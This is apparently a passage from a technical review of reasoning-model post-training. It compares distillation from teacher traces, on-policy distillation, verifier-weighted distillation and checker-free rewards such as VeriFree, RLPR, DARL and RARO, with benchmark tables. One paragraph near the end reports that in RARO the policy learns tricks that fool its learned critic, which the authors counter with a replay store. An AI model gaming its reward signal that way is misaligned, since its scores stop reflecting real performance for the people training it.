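Only some of these curves flatten. On AIME, the gain per tenfold increase in data falls from about 22 points to 14, which is still large. Scores on MATH-500 have almost stopped improving, while on LiveCodeBench the gain rises from 3 points to 21. Guha and colleagues report that their curves have dips and jumps that random variation between runs doesn't fully explain, so the exact slopes aren't reliable. The 12,000 examples were also a subset containing only complete traces. But there is no sign of a general plateau before a million examples.

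In Yu and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, SFT levelled off between 10,000 and 20,000 examples. Their student models were of similar size, but worked on problems with diagrams and learned from weaker teachers. The point where SFT levels off therefore seems to depend on the questions and the teacher.

The recipe needs only about 75,000 questions to produce 1.2 million examples, because it uses sixteen answers per question. Sampling the teacher repeatedly worked about as well as finding new questions. The best teacher was QwQ-32B, even though R1 had higher scores, including a 23-point lead on one science benchmark. Students learned more from QwQ-32B in mathematics, programming and science.

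Guha and colleagues tested two models that other groups had trained with reinforcement learning, AceReason and Skywork-OR1. Both started from DeepSeek's distilled 7B model, which averaged 42.9% over twelve benchmarks. Reinforcement learning on 57,000 problems raised this to 52.9% for AceReason, and 119,000 problems raised it to 51.6% for Skywork-OR1. The model trained to imitate 1.2 million traces scored higher, averaging 55.3%. But training with a verifier still added about ten points to DeepSeek's model, which had already learned from 800,000 traces.

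### Filtering the traces by correctness

Discarding the teacher's wrong answers mostly doesn't help, though we would expect it to if correctness judgements are so valuable. Muennighoff and colleagues kept all 1,000 traces, although their grader judged only 53.6% of them correct.

Guha and colleagues tested filtering directly. They generated 63,200 answers to mathematics questions, applied each filter and trained a student model on 31,600 of the answers that remained. The student averaged 40.0% over eight benchmarks when a GPT model checked the answers, compared with 41.6% when it trained on a random half of them. For programming, they trained on 16,000 examples, and filtering with tests written by a language model lowered the LiveCodeBench score from 38.5% to 36.0%.

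The effect may depend on the size of the student. Guha and colleagues retrained two models on an unfiltered version of an earlier dataset of 114,000 traces:

| Student | Trained on verified traces | Trained on unverified traces |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 41.9% | 45.0% |
| 32 billion parameters | 64.5% | 62.1% |

Filtering may fail to help for several reasons. The checkers make mistakes, and answer matching works especially badly for proofs. When Guha and colleagues removed proof questions to make checking more accurate, the average score fell from 41.9% to 39.4%. A filter also tends to remove the hardest questions, because the teacher gets those wrong most often. And a long trace with a wrong final answer can still contain plenty of sound reasoning.

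Another experiment supports that last explanation. Guha and colleagues cut the passages where the teacher reconsiders its work, which shortened the average trace from 11,593 tokens to 328. The student's average score fell from 51.4% to 26.3%. When training a small student, extended reasoning in a trace seems to matter much more than a correct final answer.

This weakens the case for checking a strong teacher's output, at least for small students. It has less bearing on checking the student's own attempts, where a verifier can reveal the student's mistakes.

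### How on-policy distillation works

A student that trains only on its teacher's text never sees how to recover from its own mistakes. On-policy distillation addresses this by having the teacher assess text that the student wrote:

1. The student samples a complete solution.
2. The teacher reads the solution and computes, at each position, the probability it would have given to the student's next token.
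3. Each token gets a score, which is positive if the teacher finds the token more likely than the student does and negative if it finds it less likely.
4. Training raises the probability of tokens with positive scores and lowers it for tokens with negative ones.

The score for token y_t is

$$A_t = \log \frac{\pi_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

where π_T is the teacher's probability and π_θ the student's. Averaged over the student's own samples at one position, the score is minus the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the student is from the teacher. It reaches zero only when the two give every token the same probability.

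In the baker's problem, one rollout was "6 × 8 = 48; 48 + 30 = 78". GRPO gave every token in it an advantage of −0.58. The table uses invented probabilities to show what a teacher might do.

| Token | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Score from teacher | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 (after 6 × 8 =) | 0.90 | 0.99 | +0.10 | −0.58 |
| + | 0.60 | 0.02 | −3.40 | −0.58 |
| 78 (after 48 + 30 =) | 0.98 | 0.99 | +0.01 | −0.58 |

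The teacher's scores penalise the plus sign but not the correct multiplication. They don't penalise the wrong final answer either, because 48 + 30 is 78. The teacher scores each step given the steps before it, without anyone checking the final result.

This feedback is much denser than a 0/1 reward. For a 10,000-token solution, the teacher provides 10,000 scores and the verifier provides one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the teacher's information as growing with the length of the solution, while the verifier's stays constant. The teacher also provides feedback when every attempt in a group fails, a case where the model learns nothing from GRPO. But as with ordinary demonstrations, much of this information may have little to do with solving the problem.

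Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compares on-policy distillation with reinforcement learning. Both runs started from the same 8-billion-parameter model, which had already learned from a teacher's traces.

| Training | AIME 2024, one attempt | AIME 2024, 64 attempts | AIME 2025, one attempt | AIME 2025, 64 attempts | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traces only | 55.0% | 90.0% | 42.8% | 83.3% | – |
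| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 90.0% | 55.5% | 83.3% | 17,920 |
| Then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 93.3% | 65.5% | 86.7% | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation was more accurate with a tenth of the GPU-hours, which is probably the strongest single result in favour of teachers. The 1,800 GPU-hours don't include the compute used to create the teacher, however. Alibaba kept the method for later models. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes the same two phases for small models, SFT on the teacher's outputs followed by on-policy distillation.

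### What a verifier adds to a teacher

The teacher's scores don't depend on whether the answer is right, so training on them can make a student worse. *Reward-Aligned Reweighting for On-Policy Distillation* (Xu, Su and colleagues, 2026) proves that a small step towards the teacher lowers the student's expected reward whenever the teacher tends to give higher scores to tokens from which the student is less likely to succeed.

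Suppose a problem can be solved by a short, clever method or a long, routine one. The student uses each method half the time and succeeds on 20% of its attempts with the clever method and 60% with the routine one, for an average of 40%. The teacher uses the clever method 90% of the time. If the student copies that preference without getting better at the clever method, its success rate falls to 24%.

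Xu and colleagues use a verifier to adjust how much each of the teacher's scores counts. If the student's solution is correct, the positive scores count for more and the negative ones for less. If it is wrong, the weighting is the other way round. The weight is

$$g_t = \text{sigmoid}\left(\beta\,\frac{z A_t}{\nu}\right)$$

where z is +1 for a correct solution and −1 for a wrong one, ν is the median size of the scores in that solution, and β is a constant that they set to 0.001. Such a small β still has an effect because most tokens barely differ between teacher and student. If the median score is 0.001 in size, a token with a score of −2 gets a weight of 0.88 in a wrong solution and 0.12 in a correct one. The method then rescales the weights so that the total amount of correction in each solution stays the same.

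Shi, Ermon and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable On-Policy Distillation*, adjust the whole problem instead of each token. The student writes four solutions, and the method measures the correlation c between how much the teacher prefers each solution and whether the verifier accepts it. The student then trains towards a modified teacher,

$$q(a) \propto \pi_T(a)^{1+\lambda c}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)^{-\lambda c}$$

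where a is a possible next token, π_ref is the student before training and λ is 0.25. Suppose there are two possible tokens, and the teacher gives one of them a probability of 60% where the original student gave it 30%. If the teacher's preferences match the verifier's perfectly (c = 1), the target rises to 67%, beyond the teacher. If they are exactly opposed (c = −1), it falls to 52%.

Both groups tested their methods on mathematics with student models of two sizes. In each study the teacher was a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model already trained with reinforcement learning. Shi and colleagues averaged their scores over eight benchmarks, and Xu and colleagues over seven.

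| Training signal | Shi, 4B student | Shi, 1.7B student | Xu, 4B student | Xu, 1.7B student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher only | 64.71% | 50.88% | 48.4% | 42.7% |
| Teacher, with GRPO simply added | 64.75% | 50.97% | 49.6% | 43.8% |
| Teacher, adjusted by the verifier | 66.38% | 53.32% | 50.8% | 46.2% |
| Score of the teacher itself | 64.16% | 64.16% | 46.4% | 46.4% |

The verifier added between 1.7 and 3.5 points over the teacher alone, but some of this gain did not come from judging correctness. When Shi and colleagues pushed the student beyond the teacher by a fixed amount, without a verifier, the student scored 65.25% and 52.34%, which leaves about one point for the verifier in each case. The verifier could influence only about a third of the problems, since in roughly 65% of groups all four solutions were right or all four were wrong.

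Xu and colleagues ran a similar control by shuffling the verifier's judgements among the solutions. On three benchmarks, the 1.7B student averaged 45.8% with the true judgements, 44.1% with shuffled ones and 42.6% with only the teacher. So around half of the improvement remained when the judgements carried no information about the solutions. Reversing the weighting lowered the score by 3.8 points, to slightly below the teacher-only result. Each variant had a single training run, and these figures could easily shift by half a point or so.

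### The verifier behind the teacher

One explanation for the verifier's small contribution is that the student had already received its information through the teacher. Xu and colleagues trained the teacher, Qwen3-4B, with GRPO on about 17,000 mathematics problems, then distilled it into the students on the same problems. A verifier's feedback on those problems had therefore shaped the teacher before distillation began.

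The same is true of R1. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, its predecessor R1-Zero learned from rewards for correct answers and proper formatting, without demonstrations, and rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024. R1 trained first on a few thousand demonstrations and then by reinforcement learning with similar rewards. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) adds that DeepSeek used rejection sampling to select solutions for R1's fine-tuning set of about 800,000 samples. The distillation set is the same size and appears to be the same data. If so, verification shaped the traces both through the teacher's training and through the selection of solutions.

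The clearest example is the 4B student in Shi and colleagues' study, which is the same model as its teacher but without the reinforcement learning. Distillation raised the student's score from 36.0% to 64.7%, close to the teacher's 64.2%. Imitation transferred the whole 28-point improvement very efficiently, but reinforcement learning had produced that improvement in the teacher. Similarly, Hou and colleagues' SFT model matched the GRPO-trained model only when it learned from that model's solutions.

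This is a serious objection to the claim that imitation makes verifiers unnecessary. It also affects how to count data. Comparing 800,000 demonstrations with some number of labelled rollouts leaves out the very large number of checked attempts used to train the teacher, which a strict accounting would include.

The objection is much weaker as practical advice. A developer who can already use R1 doesn't have to repeat its training, and one teacher can serve many students, as when DeepSeek distilled R1 into six. In the Qwen3 comparison, each student saved about 16,000 GPU-hours. If creating a teacher took a million GPU-hours, about 62 such students would make up for it, or fewer if people also used the teacher directly.

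### Whether a student can pass its teacher

Small students usually score below their teachers. DeepSeek's 32B student trailed R1 on all four benchmarks, and Shi and colleagues' 1.7B student finished 13 points below its teacher. But the two 4B students beat teachers of the same size, by 0.6 and 2.0 points without a verifier during distillation and by 2.2 and 4.4 points with one. These margins are small compared with what the teachers had gained from reinforcement learning, so a developer who wants to go far beyond the best available model can't rely on students surpassing their teachers.

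Imitation has a different kind of advantage when models get many attempts at each problem. In the Qwen3 comparison, reinforcement learning raised single-attempt accuracy on AIME 2024 by 12.6 points but left accuracy with 64 attempts at 90.0%. It made the model more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve. On-policy distillation raised both figures, which would fit the idea that a teacher can supply methods the student lacks. However, its gain with 64 attempts was only 3.3 points on each exam, or one extra problem out of 30. In *The Invisible Leash*, SFT led by almost 12 points with 256 attempts, which is better evidence for the same pattern.

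### When there is no stronger teacher

Developers of the most capable models have no stronger model to imitate, which Shi and colleagues list as a limitation of their method. DeepSeek also thinks that going beyond current limits may still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning. Developers of weaker models do have stronger teachers, but on-policy distillation requires the teacher's token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. Ordinary SFT requires only the teacher's text, so Muennighoff and colleagues could use Gemini.

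Human experts are one alternative, but Mendes, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation*, note that an expert solution to a very hard problem can cost more than $1,000. Training directly on such solutions also makes a reasoning model worse, because people skip steps that the model needs to write out. They instead have the model rewrite each solution in its own style and fill in the missing steps. They then train the model on the rewritten solutions while discouraging it from jumping to conclusions it knows only from the expert.

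The test used 417 AIME problems that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had failed in all 32 attempts. Training on the rewritten solutions improved accuracy on harder benchmarks when the model was allowed up to 128 attempts, whereas training with GRPO on the same problems reduced it. The test puts GRPO at a disadvantage, since GRPO can't learn from problems the model never solves, but those are also the problems for which a developer would be most willing to pay an expert. The approach also works for proofs, which a simple answer checker can't grade.

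A model can also act as its own teacher. In on-policy self-distillation, the student sees only the problem, while a copy of the same model also sees the reference solution and scores the student's tokens. *DASH* (Hou, Tang and colleagues, 2026) improved how this method weights the scores and gained 1.4 to 3.2 points at three model sizes. But its reference solutions came from an OpenThoughts dataset, and reasoning models such as R1 generated the solutions in those datasets, so a stronger teacher was probably still involved.

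In *Learning from Own Solutions*, Shan, Guo and colleagues (2026) use no outside solutions. The model attempts a problem several times, and a verifier identifies the correct attempts. A copy of the model then rereads every attempt alongside one of the correct solutions. Tokens whose probabilities change a lot are likely to matter more, so GRPO gives them more weight. This beat ordinary GRPO by 8.1% across five benchmarks and also did better than on-policy distillation from an external teacher. Training the model to imitate the copy worked less well than GRPO in all five versions they tried, partly because different correct solutions pull the model towards an average that may not solve the problem. The weighted version of GRPO encourages or discourages each attempt based on the verifier's result, and uses the comparison with a correct solution only to choose which tokens to change most.

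## Rewards that need no checker

Reinforcement learning has to score a model's attempts, but the score doesn't have to come from checking an answer. If the training set includes a reference answer, the score can be the probability the model assigns to that answer after its own reasoning. People who favour this approach agree that rewards matter but think the checker is replaceable. The evidence mostly supports them on problems with short answers. When answers are long or many different ones would be acceptable, the probability of one reference answer is a much less reliable reward, so researchers have had to modify it or train a critic instead.

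### From a checked answer to a probability

Zhou and colleagues call their method VeriFree and derive it from the ordinary RLVR objective. A rollout consists of reasoning z and an answer y, and it earns 1 if y is the same string as the reference answer y*. The expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\sum_{y} \pi_\theta(y \mid x, z)\,\mathbb{1}\{y = y^*\}\right] = \mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\pi_\theta(y^* \mid x, z)\right]$$

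The sum covers every answer the model could write, but only the reference answer y* has a nonzero reward, so the sum reduces to the probability of y* given the reasoning.

Suppose the model writes three reasoning traces for the baker's problem, where the answer is 18. The second trace stops before the subtraction, so the model would have to subtract while writing the answer. The probabilities are invented. Each trace's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of the other two, which is how VeriFree compares traces.

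| Reasoning | Probability of 18 | Reward from a checker | VeriFree reward | VeriFree advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 8 = 48; 48 − 30 = | 0.95 | 1 in 95% of samples, otherwise 0 | 0.95 | +0.735 |
| 6 × 8 = 48, and the baker sells 30 | 0.40 | 1 in 40% of samples, otherwise 0 | 0.40 | −0.090 |
| 6 + 8 = 14; 30 − 14 = | 0.03 | 1 in 3% of samples, otherwise 0 | 0.03 | −0.645 |

Both rewards have the same average, but the checker's also depends on which answer the model samples after its reasoning. If the model writes the three traces equally often, the checker's reward has a variance of about 0.25. Differences between the traces, which training should respond to, account for 0.14 of that. The remaining 0.11 comes from sampling the answer, and VeriFree removes it. Zhou and colleagues prove that the variance of VeriFree's gradient is also no higher than that of the checker's, because VeriFree's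 gradient is the average of the checker's over all the answers that could follow the reasoning.

About three quarters of the randomness in this example comes from the second trace. When the reasoning makes a right or wrong answer nearly certain, a checker's reward is already predictable, so VeriFree gains little. Good reasoning usually makes the answer nearly certain, so VeriFree may often reduce the randomness only modestly.

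Writing p for the probability of the reference answer, the gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}_{z}\Big[\,p\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z \mid x) + p\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x, z)\Big]$$

The first term makes useful reasoning more likely. The second is SFT on the reference answer, weighted by how well the reasoning supports it. Computing p takes one pass through the model and requires no second model in memory. The characters on either side of the join between the reasoning and the inserted answer can merge into a single token, so Zhou and colleagues cut each rollout at a point where merging can't happen. Cutting by text alone made training unstable.

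VeriFree's success doesn't contradict Setlur and colleagues' theorem about imitation without a reward, because VeriFree trains on a reward. It still relies on a judgement about what is correct, made by whoever supplied the reference answer.

### What to do with flawed reasoning

Two earlier methods reach a similar algorithm from SFT. They aim to raise the log-probability of the reference answer, averaged over all the reasoning the model might write. That is hard to optimise directly, so they raise a lower bound,

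$$\log \mathbb{E}_z\left[\pi_\theta(y^* \mid x, z)\right] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_z\left[\log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x, z)\right]$$

which makes log p the reward for each trace. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, developed the version that Zhou and colleagues call JLB, for Jensen's lower bound. The other version is LaTRO, which Chen, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Hidden Reasoners*, proposed. It also penalises reasoning that drifts from what the original model would write. On GSM8K, LaTRO improved accuracy by an average of 12.5% over three base models and 9.6% over SFT.

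Taking the logarithm of the reward changes which traces training favours. For the three traces above, the log rewards are −0.05, −0.92 and −3.51, so the unfinished trace now gets an advantage of +0.86 instead of −0.09. The logarithm penalises the worst trace so heavily that the unfinished one scores well by comparison.

Another difference is that VeriFree weights the answer term by p, while JLB and LaTRO give it a fixed weight of 1. Zhou and colleagues give the example of reasoning that subtracts two apples and arrives at 7, when the correct answer is 6. JLB and LaTRO still train the model to write 6 after that reasoning, which could teach it to ignore its own working.

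The fixed weight trains the model most strongly on the most flawed reasoning. The push on a single-token answer's score, before the model turns scores into probabilities, is the weight times 1 − p. With a weight of 1, that is 0.05 for the best trace in the table and 0.97 for the worst. VeriFree's push on the worst trace is only 0.03.

But this criticism doesn't apply to another version of Tang and colleagues' method, which takes the logarithm after averaging over several traces. In its gradient, each trace's weight is its share of the total probability, which would be 69%, 29% and 2% here. That is close to VeriFree's weighting, and Tang and colleagues found that this multi-trace version generally did better than the single-trace one.

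The two groups also disagree about results. Zhou and colleagues cite an earlier version of Tang and colleagues' paper as showing that these methods consistently do worse than RLVR. In the later version, the method, now called JEPO, matches RLVR on mathematics with checkable answers. On a dataset where a checker could handle only some of the problems, JEPO did better because it could train on all of them. It also beat SFT on mathematical proofs, as measured by the likelihood of reference proofs, but this measure doesn't test whether the model's own proofs are valid.

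### VeriFree against a trained verifier

Zhou and colleagues trained three Qwen3 base models on about 61,000 questions from many subjects, all with reference answers shorter than seven tokens. The comparison runs used a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier that another group had trained to judge whether two answers are equivalent. The two smaller models each went through the data roughly once, with 16 questions per step and eight rollouts per question, and produced about 512,000 rollouts.

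SuperGPQA is a broad test like MMLU-Pro and covers 285 graduate-level disciplines. The last column is the average of six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Training | MMLU-Pro | SuperGPQA | GPQA | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | None | 33.3% | 17.4% | 17.7% | 35.8% |
| | Verifier | 47.0% | 24.5% | 36.4% | 43.2% |
| | VeriFree | 46.9% | 24.8% | 30.3% | 39.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | None | 47.2% | 24.7% | 24.7% | 45.1% |
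| | Verifier | 63.0% | 34.3% | 44.4% | 48.3% |
| | VeriFree | 63.5% | 35.1% | 42.4% | 52.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 59.8% | 31.0% | 38.9% | 53.3% |
| | Verifier | 65.9% | 37.1% | 43.9% | 54.3% |
| | VeriFree | 67.2% | 38.0% | 44.4% | 57.6% |

VeriFree and training with a verifier score almost the same on the two broad tests. On GPQA and mathematics, VeriFree trails at 1.7 billion parameters and leads at 8 billion. This may be because a stronger model's probabilities are a better guide to its reasoning, but a few single runs can't establish this. Most of VeriFree's mathematics lead at 4 billion comes from GSM8K, where the verifier-trained model scored 72.5%, slightly below the untrained one. Oddly, VeriFree also lowered the 8-billion model's score on Minerva from 38.2% to 30.5%, while training with the verifier left it almost unchanged.

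The comparison also uses only one verifier, which is fallible and whose reward included penalties for bad formatting and for answers of the wrong length. It supports replacing a small trained verifier with VeriFree when answers are short, but it doesn't show that VeriFree would match an exact checker.

### Long reference answers

The seven-token limit exists because VeriFree's reward is a product with one factor for each token of the answer. If a 100-token answer has a probability of 0.9 at every token, the product is about 0.00003. At 0.85 per token, it is around 300 times smaller. With answers this long, most rewards would be close to zero, and their ratios would depend heavily on small differences in wording.

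*RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses the average token probability instead. In the paper's example, the three tokens of an answer have probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9. Raising the first to 0.05 makes the product five times larger but moves the average only from 0.54 to 0.55. RLPR then subtracts the score the answer gets with no reasoning, so that reasoning doesn't earn credit for an answer that was already easy to predict. It also drops questions on which all the attempts score about the same.

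In their tests on Qwen2.5-7B, replacing the average with a sequence-likelihood reward cut accuracy from 55.4% to 33.5% on TheoremQA, a set of science questions that require theorems, and from 56.5% to 34.2% on Minerva. Both scores are below the untrained model's, so when answers are longer, training with the wrong reward can be worse than not training at all.

The main comparison covers seven benchmarks, and the training data was about 77,000 questions outside mathematics.

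| Training | Gemma2-2B | Llama3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.9% | 35.6% | 40.9% |
| RLVR with a rule-based checker | 25.3% | 38.5% | 52.6% |
| RL with a trained verifier | – | – | 52.0% |
| VeriFree | – | – | 49.4% |
| RLPR | 26.0% | 42.3% | 53.6% |

RLPR does better each time, but the rule-based checker is a weak baseline on this data. Yu and colleagues had people label answers and measured how often each reward ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one. The rules did so 95% of the time in mathematics but only 61% of the time on general questions, where chance is 50%. Mathematics, where the rules work, is a fairer test of whether checkers are unnecessary. There, adding RLPR's reward to the rule-based one raised the TheoremQA score from 44.8% to 48.8% and lowered the Minerva score from 50.0% to 49.0%.

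Averaging has its own drawbacks. The average token probability is no longer the chance of answering correctly, so the argument that links VeriFree to RLVR doesn't apply. Easy tokens can also mask a large change in the probability of the important one. Suppose the reference answer is "18 rolls are left", in four tokens. The token "18" has a probability of 0.95 after good reasoning and 0.03 after flawed reasoning, while the other three tokens have 0.98 either way. Each formula in the table turns these four probabilities into a reward in a different way.

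| Reward | Method | After good reasoning | After flawed reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | VeriFree | 0.89 | 0.03 |
| Log of the product | JLB | −0.11 | −3.57 |
| Average | RLPR | 0.97 | 0.74 |
| Geometric mean | Native Reasoning Training | 0.97 | 0.41 |
| Average weighted towards difficult tokens | Native Reasoning Training | 0.95 | 0.05 |

*Native Reasoning Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) puts the earlier methods into this common framework and adds the last two rewards. In the weighted average, each token's weight is the negative log of its probability without reasoning. If "18" has a probability of 0.05, its weight is 3.0, while each easy token gets 0.02. The reward then depends almost entirely on the token that reasoning can help with.

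They trained three models on 200,000 question–answer pairs from a general instruction dataset, using their own implementations of the earlier methods. The table gives the average of nine benchmark scores. (The averages in the paper are about two points higher for the Llama models and don't match the individual scores.)

| Training | Llama-3.2-3B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on the answers | 34.5% | 40.0% | 43.3% |
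| JLB | 32.0% | 37.6% | 46.5% |
| VeriFree | 33.2% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| RLPR | 33.6% | 43.7% | 48.8% |
| Geometric mean | 35.4% | 47.0% | 53.0% |
| Weighted average | 38.2% | 46.3% | 54.5% |

All three earlier methods did worse than SFT on the smallest model. With RLPR, the two Llama models' reasoning soon became short and repetitive. This fits the worry about easy tokens, because training does little to reinforce reasoning if most of the reward is available without it. The original RLPR experiments didn't have this problem, but they used other base models and data, and included a filter that may have prevented it.

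The new rewards clearly did better here. On GSM8K, the 8B model reached 76.0% with the weighted average, compared with 65.0% with RLPR and 29.0% with SFT. But SFT trained only on answers, without worked reasoning, so its score is weak evidence about imitating a strong teacher's traces. Wang and colleagues also report no RLVR run, so we don't know how the new rewards compare with a real checker.

### Questions with many good answers

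A second problem is that the reference is only one of many acceptable answers. Suppose that after some sound reasoning, the model writes "18 rolls" 60% of the time and "18" 35% of the time. A good checker would accept both and give the reasoning an average reward of 0.95. If the reference were "18", VeriFree would give it 0.35 and train the model to use that format more often.

For short mathematical answers, having only one form of the reference answer matters little. Zhou and colleagues collected equivalent forms of the reference answers to 12,000 mathematics problems, and training with all of them was only slightly better than training with one. Explanations and essays are much harder, because nobody can list all the acceptable versions.

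*DARL* adds a small bonus to RLPR for answers that differ from the reference. Let r* be the average token probability of the reference answer after some reasoning, and r the same quantity for the answer that the model actually wrote. The reward is

$$0.99\,r^* + 0.01\,(r^* - r) \quad \text{if } 0 \le r^* - r \le \frac{r^*}{10}$$

and 0.99r* otherwise. If r* is 0.80, an answer with r = 0.75 gets a bonus, but one with r = 0.60 differs too much and gets none. The assumption is that if the model finds the two answers about equally plausible, they probably mean the same thing. The bonus also shrinks when the model has little confidence in the reference.

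On Qwen2.5-7B, DARL raised the average on six reasoning benchmarks from RLPR's 50.0% to 51.3%, and nearly all of that gain came from the 30 problems of AIME 2024. The gain on seven tests of logic, programming and writing was much larger, from 37.0% to 46.5%. However, VeriFree scored 43.6% on the same tests without any bonus for variety, so most of the gain may come from correcting a weakness in RLPR. DARL's bonus also can't exceed 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, so it seems surprising that it could add nine points. GRPO may magnify it, because dividing by the standard deviation makes small differences count when all the attempts in a group score about the same.

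DARL still needs a reference answer, and its bonus rewards only rewordings of that answer, not completely different answers that are just as good. Poetry is an extreme case, since there is no reason why a good poem should make one particular existing poem more probable. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, tried rewards based on the probability of the expert's poem. A 7-billion-parameter model's poetry score rose only from 54.0 to 55.4 out of 100, while SFT reached 65.4.

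### A critic trained on expert answers

Cai and colleagues' own method, RARO, learns the reward from the demonstrations. It is a practical form of the adversarial imitation that theorists had suggested. One language model plays two roles, the policy that answers questions and the critic that compares answers:

1. The policy reasons about a question and writes an answer.
2. The critic sees that answer next to the expert's, without labels. It reasons about them, then either picks the one it takes to be the expert's or declares a tie.
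3. The critic earns 1 for picking the expert's answer and about 0.55 for a tie.
4. The policy earns 1 if the critic picks the policy's answer and 0.6 for a tie.
5. GRPO updates the model on both roles together.

The tie option is meant for when the policy's answers become as good as the expert's. The critic can then only guess between the two, for an average reward of 0.5, so calling a tie gives it a higher reward. The policy gets a steady 0.6 from a tie instead of a random 1 or 0. Removing the tie option lowered accuracy on one test from 41.3% to 38.6%.

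The first test was Countdown, where the model has to combine four numbers to make 24. GPT-5 supplied the expert answers. For DeepMath, a set of about 103,000 mathematics problems, the demonstrations were final answers without the reasoning. For each model, the table shows the better of two variants of the probability reward.

| Task and model | Before training | SFT | Probability reward | RARO | RLVR | RARO's distance from RLVR |
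|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5B | 2.0% | 40.7% | 2.2% | 54.4% | 57.7% | 3.3 points |
| DeepMath, 1.5B | 29.6% | 35.7% | 37.7% | 41.3% | 50.9% | 9.6 points |
| DeepMath, 3B | 39.4% | 39.0% | 43.1% | 49.1% | 55.8% | 6.7 points |
| DeepMath, 7B | 44.2% | 42.3% | 49.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% | 8.7 points |

RARO achieved 94% of RLVR's improvement on Countdown, but only 55% to 60% on DeepMath. Countdown answers are easy to check and hard to find, while checking a DeepMath answer can mean solving the problem again. This fits Swamy and colleagues' explanation that learning to judge helps when judging is simpler than answering. The critic's behaviour also fits. Its output settled at about 70% ties, apparently on DeepMath, where the final 1.5B model was right on only 41% of test problems. If the tie rate is from DeepMath, many of those ties must have rewarded wrong answers.

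The failure of probability rewards on Countdown isn't a direct test of VeriFree. One variant used the log-probability of the expert's answer, with a floor that applies when the probability is below about 1 in 22,000. An untrained model might well give one particular expression a lower probability than that, and then every attempt would get the same reward. The other variant used the geometric mean multiplied by ten, which is nearly the same reward that did well for Wang and colleagues. Several expressions can also make 24, so a trace that reaches a different one from the expert's may get no credit.

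For poetry, the expert answers were about 40,000 poems from the Poetry Foundation. GPT-5 wrote the prompts and judged the results. It preferred the model's poem to the expert's in 7.8%, 17.2% and 25.0% of cases at the three model sizes, while no other method exceeded 7%. This is the clearest success on a task that has no checker, although the evidence comes from a single AI judge and 256 test poems.

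RARO's training rewards all come from comparisons with demonstrations, and its updates never use a true correctness signal. It therefore meets Setlur and colleagues' definition of a verifier-free method, which VeriFree doesn't. Their theorem would apply if the expert were close to the base model, but GPT-5's answers probably aren't. RARO trails RLVR on every task with a checker, as we would expect from the theorem, but mistakes by the critic would explain that just as well. Outside the updates, Cai and colleagues chose which version of each model to keep by its validation performance, which for Countdown and DeepMath probably meant using a verifier to check answers.

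Training a critic alongside the policy is also less stable than using a fixed reward. The policy can find tricks that fool the critic, drop them once the critic learns to detect them, and return to them when the critic no longer does. To prevent this, half of the critic's comparisons come from a store of earlier answers. Without that store, the critic's reward swung widely after about 300 steps, the critic eventually labeled every comparison a tie, and accuracy on DeepMath fell from 41.3% to 35.4%, about the same as SFT. The critic also ended up giving only ties when it judged without reasoning first. Even with all the safeguards, rewards in the poetry runs kept oscillating.

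### Which kind of scaling the experiments tested

Cai and colleagues report that RARO has scaling trends similar to RLVR's. This could sound like evidence about growing datasets, but they varied other things:

| What varied | Range | RARO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size, on DeepMath | 1.5B to 7B | 41.3% to 57.5% | 50.9% to 66.2% |
| Attempts per problem, on DeepMath at 7B | 1 to 16 | 57.8% to 68.4% | 66.2% to 76.9% |
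| Token budget, on Countdown | 256 to 4,096 | 33.1% to 61.3% | No comparable curve |
| Amount of training data | Fixed | – | – |

RARO and RLVR improved similarly with model size, each gaining about 16 points. Their gains from multiple attempts are harder to compare, because RARO's critic chose the winner in a knockout tournament, while one set of RLVR scores comes from using the true answers to pick the best attempt. On that measure, RLVR gained 15 points at 1.5B and 20 at 3B, compared with 12 and 10 for RARO. In another table, where the settings are described as identical for all methods, RLVR gained 9 and 12 points. On Countdown with multiple attempts, RARO scored 75.0% and RLVR 71.0%. The token-budget test compared RARO with SFT, which scored 40.7% at every budget. The model tested at the largest budget, 4,096 tokens, had trained with only 2,048.

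The experiments with VeriFree, RLPR, DARL and Native Reasoning Training also each used one fixed training set, with about 61,000, 77,000, 78,000 and 200,000 items respectively. Accuracy curves over training steps show only the effect of more training on the same set, so none of these studies shows whether a checker-free reward keeps pace with a verifier as data grows.

For short answers, the derivation gives some reason to expect that additional questions would help VeriFree about as much as RLVR, because the two have the same objective. VeriFree's lower variance could reduce the number of rollouts needed per question, but it adds no information about questions outside the training set. RARO is harder to predict. More demonstrations would train the critic as well as the policy, so RARO might catch up with RLVR as data grows. But it needs more training steps than RLVR to reach the same accuracy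 on Countdown, and each step takes 15% longer there and 32% longer on DeepMath.

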